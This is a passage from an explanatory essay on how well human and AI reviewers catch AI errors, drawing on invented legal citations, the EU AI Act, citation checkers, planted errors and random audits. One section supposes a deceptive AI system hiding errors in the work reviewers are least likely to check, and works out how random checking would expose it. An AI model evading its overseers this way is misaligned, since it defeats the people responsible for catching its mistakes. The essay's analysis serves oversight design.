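If people don't have time to check everything, another AI system could check first. Priem objects that the monitor and the system it monitors are often versions of the same model, so they will have the same blind spots. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, provides some evidence for this. AI judges without a task's checklist each caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of their own model's failures than of other models' failures, after adjusting for how well the other judges did on the same runs. They also struggled with subtle failures in general, catching 82% of failures when the agent had failed at least four checks but only 32% when it had failed one.

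This is a reason to use different models as monitors and give them specific things to check, but such monitors can still be useful. Litvak's systems together caught far more errors than any one of them did alone. In *CoworkerBench*, a judge with the checklist agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

Naito raises a different objection, that someone still has to check an AI verifier. That is true, but people can do so without repeating every check, by testing the verifier on a sample of known errors and measuring the share it catches. It is harder to build a sample that resembles the errors a more capable system will make.

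### Why the citation record may be too pessimistic

Many of the lawyers who filed invented citations were reviewing their own drafts. They had asked an AI system for support, wanted the citations to be real and had to find the time to check them. A person whose only job is to find an AI system's errors wouldn't have that attachment, but independence probably helps little if the reviewer doesn't see checking references as part of the job. Peer reviewers don't write the papers they assess, and they still let most invented references through.

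Many developers who use AI agents are in the lawyers' position, because nobody else reviews the agent's code. Dedicated overseers could improve on this, but many developers don't have them.

Software can also take over the easiest checks. A program can look up every case name and compare every quotation with the published decision. If a firm runs it on every filing, the checking rate for case names and quotations becomes 100%, however careless its lawyers are.

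Automation can make human review look worse while improving overall protection. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 60 nonexistent cases and 40 misrepresented citations. People check 40% of each kind. Among those they check, they recognise 95% of the nonexistent cases and half of the misrepresented citations, so they catch about 31 of the 100 errors. If software then catches all 60 nonexistent cases, people still catch 8 of the remaining 40. Their catch rate falls from about 31% to 20%, but the firm stops 68 errors instead of 31.

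The public record also leaves out most successes, so it can't provide a starting estimate of how well people will review other systems.

Organisations can test their overseers by planting known errors in an AI system's work and recording how many the overseers examine and recognise. Practice may also help. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments improved over time, and eventually even the search results and quotations no longer made them more accurate. Help that pushed them towards the AI's verdict made them less accurate. An organisation that tested a tool on new staff could therefore misjudge its effect on the same people later.

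### Why it may be too optimistic

In a contested court case, the other side may pay someone to find errors, but most AI output has no such reader. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases in Los Angeles, so these cases show what can happen to legal review without an opponent. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each request for a default judgment. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one. They found that the court should have refused the request in 4% of cases because of serious defects, reduced the award in 10%, and required the creditor to correct errors first in 32%.

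These errors did not necessarily involve AI, and the audit can't measure what share of defective claims reviewers caught, because it included only requests that the court had granted. It does show that defective claims can get past official reviewers when nobody argues the other side. The research assistants who did the audit spent an average of 14 minutes applying the guidelines to each case, more than three times as long as court staff had. Debate between AI systems is partly an attempt to supply an opposing side, though the person judging the debate still needs time to read it.

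The question of whether a cited case exists also has a definite answer, and lawyers on both sides can usually agree on it once someone has searched the right databases. But experts may disagree for years about whether a research programme is promising or a safety argument is sound. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment than he was in 2022, partly because people can still read and understand what models produce. But he calls supervision an unsolved problem once people can no longer do that. He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 working on difficult tasks without clear answers and made little progress.

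Overseers are also harder to test when the right answer is unclear. Litvak knew what he had changed in each psychology paper, so he could count how many changes the AI systems found. To plant a subtle error in an argument and measure who catches it, a tester has to know what a correct argument looks like. Overseers who do well on tests with known answers might do much worse on the work that most needs their judgement.

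As far as anyone knows, AI systems have not placed false citations where reviewers are least likely to look. A future system trying to deceive its overseers might do so. Errors would then cluster in the unchecked work, as they did in *Lacey*. Reviewers who examined 40% of outputs and recognized 95% of the errors in them would catch 38% of all errors if the errors were spread evenly, but only 9.5% if the examined outputs contained just 10% of the errors.

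Checking at random would make such errors harder to hide. If reviewers chose 40% of outputs unpredictably and recognised 95% of the errors in them, the chance of catching at least one of five independent errors would be about 91%. That could be enough to expose a system that deceives people repeatedly, but it would be inadequate if a single error could cause a disaster. A deceptive system might also make its errors harder to recognise. Leike warned in a 2022 essay that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge than ordinary work, and the citation record provides almost no evidence about how people would cope with such work.

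The amount of AI-assisted work is also growing. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

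Naito argues that hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the work grows by a steady percentage each year. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers would delay it by about 2.6 years. If reviewers' total time stayed the same, a checking rate of 40% would fall to about 18% after three years. With a recognition rate of 50%, they would then catch only about 9% of errors. Naito's growth rates are assumptions rather than forecasts, and tools that make each check faster would slow the decline.

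The pressure is greatest where anyone can submit work, as in courts, patent offices and scientific journals. Naito contrasts these with a hospital whose fixed staff use AI to help with diagnosis, where the number of cases doesn't grow just because AI can write more. A company that runs its own AI agents has more control than a court, because it can limit the agents' output to what its staff have time to examine.

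## Rules and designs that rely on a human reviewer

Limiting how much an AI system produces gives reviewers time to check its output, but they may not use that time. Most rules on human review specify who must review, what that person must understand and what they must sign. The rules rarely require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is among the most detailed of these rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. The category includes tools that help judges research the law, but not the chatbots that lawyers use for their own research.

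The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

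Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Warnings made Vu's students check ChatGPT's summaries more often, but not its mathematics, and wrong recommendations still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. The powers to override and stop a system are useful only once the overseer has noticed something is wrong.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those fields.

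Two verifiers who each catch 80% of false matches would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent. If the second nearly always agreed with the first, they would catch little more than 80%. The word "separately" suggests independent work, but the article does not say whether the second verifier may see the first one's decision.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August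 2030.

The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", only to support its development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Short lessons have had mixed results in experiments, so this change probably matters less for catching errors than the lack of any test of whether oversight works.

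*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works and that the overseers attended a course, but would need an experiment to find out whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these requirements, which could specify what evidence of effectiveness an organisation needs.

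New York's court system adopted a model rule, effective from June 2026, that individual judges can choose to apply. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that signers must "carefully review" filings made with AI and "independently ensure" that they contain no invented cases. The signature certifies that they did so, and a false certification can bring sanctions. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited.

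These rules tell lawyers exactly what to check and make it harder to plead ignorance. They may therefore help with lawyers like Schwartz, who had never imagined that a case could be made up. But LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing without opening the cases, even though his signature already certified a reasonable inquiry. To measure what Florida's more specific certificate achieves, researchers could check every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after the amendment, without waiting for opponents to complain.

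Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that legal institutions substitute process for evidence. Lawyers must verify an AI tool's output in proportion to its reliability on the task, but the state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error rates, and at least one judge has improvised a reliability test while deciding a case. Williams wants evidence on how often the tools fail, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them.

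The British government has a much broader goal, which is for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Andy Burnham called for this in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants a G20 agreement in 2027. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

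Human control is different from human review. A person can have the authority to stop an agent and still approve its harmful actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did. An agreement that guaranteed this authority would not settle how the person should know when to use it.

### Does a flawed safeguard do harm?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things evidence suggests they cannot do. He argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

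Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This is more demanding than Article 14, which requires a system that people *can* oversee effectively.

Defenders of these rules can reply that naming a person makes clear who is responsible. Castel could fine Mata's lawyers because the duty to check was theirs, and they could not shift it to ChatGPT. If no individual had to answer for a filing, a firm might blame its software supplier and the supplier might blame the user. Someone who loses a job or a benefit also needs a reviewer who can hear an objection and change the decision, even if the reviewer is poor at spotting errors unprompted.

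This reply works best where the named person had a fair chance to do the job. Looking up a case takes minutes, so it is reasonable to punish a lawyer who didn't bother. It is less reasonable to punish a clerk who had four minutes to verify a dozen requirements. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

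Assigning responsibility and catching errors are separate reasons for involving a person, and success at one doesn't show success at the other. An institution can keep the signature so that someone answers for the decision, while assuming in its safety planning that the signer will catch no errors. Green's objection applies to institutions that use the signature as proof of safety.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professional judgement corrects a biased system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. They received recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair.

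The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less gender-biased, although the professionals' own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

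Part of the difficulty is that discrimination may be invisible in a single decision. If two applicants are about equally good, choosing the man can be defensible. The bias shows when a system chooses the man in 70 such cases out of 100. Reviewers who examined every recommendation carefully might still miss it, whereas a statistician with the full list could find it quickly. For this kind of error, an organisation needs someone to analyse decisions in bulk. The experiment's results suggest that fixing the AI also does more good than asking people to compensate for its bias.

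### Software that checks citations

A tool that looks up every citation removes the lawyer's choice about whether to run the easy check. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems can do this check and the harder ones. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations that pointed to nothing, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what the court had decided. They also added 300 language-model descriptions of court decisions, and tested the systems on 390 of the 1,300 items.

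An agent built on GPT-5 found the most errors. It could search the web and the free database CourtListener, and read the decisions it found. It caught all the nonexistent citations and wrong case names, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented citations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Across all kinds of error, it found 84.4%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 when it couldn't look anything up.

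The perfect score for nonexistent citations slightly overstates the agent's ability, because Liu and colleagues created those citations with made-up names for the published series in which court decisions appear. A lawyer might have been suspicious of them without searching. The agent also caught every wrong case name in the test, and those errors are more like ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese*, which led to a different real case.

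It also raised many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr found the same problem when they ran five reference checkers on 104 references from scholarly documents, 33 of which were faulty. The table includes three of these checkers.

| Checker | Test | Errors found | Share of its warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | Legal excerpts | 84.4% | 59% |
| GPT-5 without searching | Legal excerpts | 58.2% | 63% |
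| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Legal excerpts | 62.8% | 24% |
| RefChecker | Scholarly references | 32 of 33 | 53% (36 of 68) |
| Hallucinator | Scholarly references | 29 of 33 | 49% (28 of 57) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Scholarly references | 18 of 33 | 53% (20 of 38) |

Some false alarms came from gaps in the databases. CourtListener lacked about a tenth of the distinct citations in the original briefs. The test included 132 real citations that were missing from CourtListener, and the GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of them as errors. An agent built on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A lawyer who trusts such a warning may delete a real precedent that would have helped the client. Other apparent false alarms were actual mistakes in the original briefs, so Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key.

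Software can also fail by not checking. In 36.7% of the errors the GPT-5 agent missed, it used up its 30 permitted steps before verifying the citation. In others it stopped early or returned its answer in the wrong format. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. A firm using an agent like this would need a record of which citations it finished checking, since "no errors found" could otherwise mean that the agent ran out of steps.

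Newer models would probably score higher, but they can't read page numbers that a free database doesn't include. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson call for free access to the official versions of court decisions. They also suggest that courts consider screening documents at or before filing, which would protect readers when lawyers don't run a check themselves.

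The harder task is deciding whether a real source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested fourteen configurations of language models on passages paired with the text of the cited source. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the source was an unrelated case, but when it was the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it was on the same topic, a mistake a hurried lawyer might also make.

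False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If ten of 1,000 citations gave a page that doesn't support the claim, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, at its measured rates for court opinions, would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 130 of the 990 good citations. A reviewer would have to investigate about 136 warnings to find six errors, and might stop taking the warnings seriously. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about 41 false alarms but catch about four errors. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page increased both the errors caught and the false alarms.

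Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report better results on a related task. They created 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court and asked models whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models answered correctly up to 97% of the time. Even when given the whole decision, models accepted some unsupported claims, and they were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. They did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision had not cited.

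An existence check can verify the quotations, figures and sources that a safety argument uses, which leaves people more time for the argument itself. It can't settle whether the argument is sound or whether a research plan is promising. Because people may read a clean result as approval of the whole document, a citation checker's report should show separately whether the case exists, whether the quotation matches and whether anyone has judged if the case supports the claim. A single green tick would encourage the same mistake that people made with the web agent's list of completed requirements.

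### Planted errors

Airports have long used a practice called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the item was not real. The practice measures performance and also exposes screeners to targets more often, since people miss more targets when they seldom see one.

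Experimental evidence supports the second purpose. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from overlooking rare targets. Most failed. The method that worked was to interrupt the search with short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. When people returned to searching for rare targets without feedback, they remained more willing to report one.

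Planting errors also solves much of the incentive problem that better AI creates. In the earlier example, a lawyer using the better AI model would spend $600 on checking a brief only if exposure cost more than about $67,000. If the firm planted an error in one brief in ten and always recorded whether the lawyer found it, a loss of just over $6,000 would be enough:

**0.1 × 1 × $6,000 = $600**

That figure would stay the same however reliable the AI became, because the firm chooses how often to plant errors. The loss could be a missed bonus, so the firm wouldn't need a court to impose a penalty.

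A firm that planted errors could measure the checking rate and the recognition rate separately by also logging which sources the reviewer opened. It would need a fairly large number of tests for a precise estimate. If a reviewer caught 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If the reviewer caught 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%.

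The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If a firm planted citations to law reports that don't exist, its lawyers might learn to spot those at a glance and still miss a real case that had been misrepresented. They might also stop checking once they had caught every planted error, assuming there was nothing left to find.

A planted error can also spread beyond its intended use. When Judge Castel published his decision in *Mata*, he attached the text of *Varghese* with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, still added the invented case and linked the citations inside it, some of them to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. A firm that planted false citations in live drafts would need to remove them automatically before filing, or else use them only in practice sessions like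 those of Wolfe and colleagues.

A tester can plant errors even in some work that has no definite answer. For example, the tester could reverse a step in a safety argument or delete a crucial limitation from a research summary, then see who notices. But this only measures whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes the tester knows how to make. If nobody can tell whether an AI system's new research strategy is wise, a tester can't plant one that is known to be unwise.

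### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs try to make people think before the AI influences them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call these designs "cognitive forcing functions". In *To Trust or to Think*, they tested three of them with 199 people who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's recommendation, another made people wait for the recommendation, and the third showed it only on request.

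Together, the three versions reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations, compared with designs that showed only the recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its software by asking employees which version they liked could easily reject the more effective one.

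Later evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, and so more resistant to good advice as well as bad. Recording findings first did not make the task take longer.

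Hiding the AI's verdict can also help by leaving people to judge the evidence themselves, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments. But asking a lawyer to guess whether a citation is sound before seeing the tool's answer would add nothing unless the lawyer also looked up the cited case.

Forcing an independent judgement has one advantage over the other designs. It can reveal what an AI system left out. Williams points out that a reviewer can check an invented citation against the legal record, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent it omits. The only way to find the omission is to redo the research. A lawyer who had already spent an hour on the question might know which case was missing.

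That hour is also the main drawback. Nobody would use an agent to write a large program if they had to write the program themselves first. A firm could instead have people do a random sample of the work without AI, or have them do a smaller task before they see the AI's result. For example, reviewers of the timetable program in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment might have done better if they had first written down what should happen when one class ends at the moment another starts.

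Reviewers can use this approach where there is no definite answer. Two experts can write down their main worries about a research plan before reading the AI's assessment, then investigate any worry that the AI didn't mention. But their first thoughts may be wrong, and disagreement with the AI does not show who made the mistake.

### Paying people to find errors

A reviewer who works for the author gains little from finding a problem, while an opponent in court may win the case by finding one. Organisations can create a similar motive by paying outsiders to find errors. The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a published paper and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are.

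The fixed fee is important if errors are rare, because a reward paid only for errors found would have to be very large, like the accuracy bonuses discussed earlier. But a fixed fee pays even a reviewer who barely looks. Planting a few errors and paying the reviewer for finding those too would give them a regular reason to search, even when the work contained no real mistakes.

Rewards also encourage people to report things that aren't errors. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws. The payments had led to more checking, but they had also brought in a large number of worthless reports, many written with AI, which had become a burden on the reviewers.

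A small charge for false alarms can discourage this. If a reviewer earns $100 for each confirmed error and loses $25 for each false alarm, reporting a suspicion pays when its chance of being right is more than 20%:

**25 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.2**

A higher charge would reduce false alarms, but it would also make reviewers keep quiet about subtle problems they were unsure of. Where a missed error could be disastrous, the organisation should accept more false alarms and hire enough people to investigate them.

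For unsettled questions, paying a motivated critic works better than checking whether sources exist. Courts have long used opposing lawyers for disputes in which both sides have a reasonable case. The method still needs a judge who can tell a real flaw from a persuasive complaint, and researchers testing AI-assisted judging have found that people often can't. The critic must also be independent in practice. A critic who is rewarded for finding errors but wants more work from the company under review also has a reason not to cause trouble.

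### Random audits

A random audit examines a sample of work that reviewers have already approved. It can estimate how many errors got through without anyone complaining, a number missing from court records and the database of hallucination cases.

Take an organisation whose reviewers approved 9,970 of an AI system's 10,000 outputs and rejected 30 that contained real errors. Auditors choose 500 of the approved outputs at random, examine them thoroughly and find five errors. That is 1% of the sample, so the approved outputs probably contain about 100 errors altogether. The catch rate is then:

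**30 ÷ (30 + 100) = 23%**

The estimate is rough because the auditors found only five errors, and the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 48%. The estimate also assumes that the auditors found every error in their sample. If they recognised only half, about 200 errors remain and the catch rate is 13%. Auditors who miss the same errors as the reviewers will therefore make review look more effective than it is.

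A firm that files thousands of briefs can audit a random sample to estimate what share of their errors its lawyers miss, as long as the tools and kinds of work don't change much. Williams objects that a generated document is a single piece of writing, so a judgement about one does not generalise to others. That objection holds for individual briefs, and an audit can't tell a client whether a particular filing is sound.

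Airport security shows how much audits can reveal. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers faced body scanners and searches as well as baggage X-rays, so the result measures how well the whole checkpoint works rather than how well screeners read images. The whole checkpoint matters more to passengers, and planting pictures in X-rays could not have exposed a failure in the body searches.

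The public learned of that result from a leak. Publishing such figures routinely would allow clients, courts and regulators to compare organisations, and would give managers a reason to improve. It would also tempt managers to improve only the number, by auditing easy work or telling reviewers when the auditors were coming. An outside body should therefore choose the sample, and the published rate should come with its range of uncertainty and a list of the kinds of error it covers. For security work, detailed results could help an attacker, so a regulator might need to see more than the public.

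Audits also change how reviewers behave, because they raise the chance that someone will discover an unchecked error. They can't have this effect if the auditors never tell the reviewers what they found, or if the results reach managers months later, when no one remembers the work.

Auditing is hardest when experts disagree about what counts as an error. One partial solution is to have two auditors work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and ten are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

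**20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together the two auditors found 25 different flaws, so about five probably remain. This estimate assumes the auditors miss things independently. If some flaws are too subtle for either of them, the true number is higher. Two experts who share a mistaken theory could agree completely and both be wrong. The audit would then give the organisation a precise but worthless number. For some decisions, the only better evidence comes later, when a forecast fails or a system behaves unexpectedly.

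### What an organisation would have to measure

An organisation that counts human review as a safeguard is making a claim about how many errors its reviewers stop. To support that claim, it first needs to know how often the AI errs before anyone reviews its work. That requires thoroughly checking a random sample of drafts and classifying each error by how much harm it would cause. The classification matters because a team that catches 95% of misspelt names but only 10% of invented precedents could have a high overall catch rate and still be a poor safeguard.

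The organisation then needs to work out the checking rate from records of what reviewers did. Reviewers' own accounts are poor evidence, since many people in the coding and puzzle experiments were confident about answers they had got wrong. A log can show that a lawyer opened a case or a programmer ran a relevant test, but not whether they paid attention, so the organisation also has to plant errors and see how many the reviewers recognise. The tests should take place during normal work, at normal speed, because people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

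The organisation should also count good outputs that reviewers rejected. Without this figure, a reviewer who rejects almost everything would look excellent. If there are several layers of review, the organisation should test them together, since they may all miss the same errors.

Finding out what people add to the automated checks is just as important. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have added almost nothing. Reviewers may be more valuable if they concentrate on errors that software can't find. Their overall catch rate could then be low even though they stop the most harmful mistakes.

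With these measurements, an organisation can estimate how many errors will get past its reviewers. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a month, 100 of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 30 of 60 realistic planted errors. The measured catch rate is 50%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as low as 38%. A cautious company would therefore plan for reviewers to miss 62 serious errors a month and decide whether it could tolerate that. If not, it would have to reduce the agents' powers, improve the review or do the work another way.

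The figures go out of date. A new model may make fewer but different errors, reviewers may grow used to the system, and managers may give them twice as much to read. Each of these changes is a reason to repeat the tests. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers has no basis for assuming that they catch 50% of errors, or any other share. Until it measures the rate, it should give the AI only the work and powers that would be acceptable if the reviewers caught nothing.
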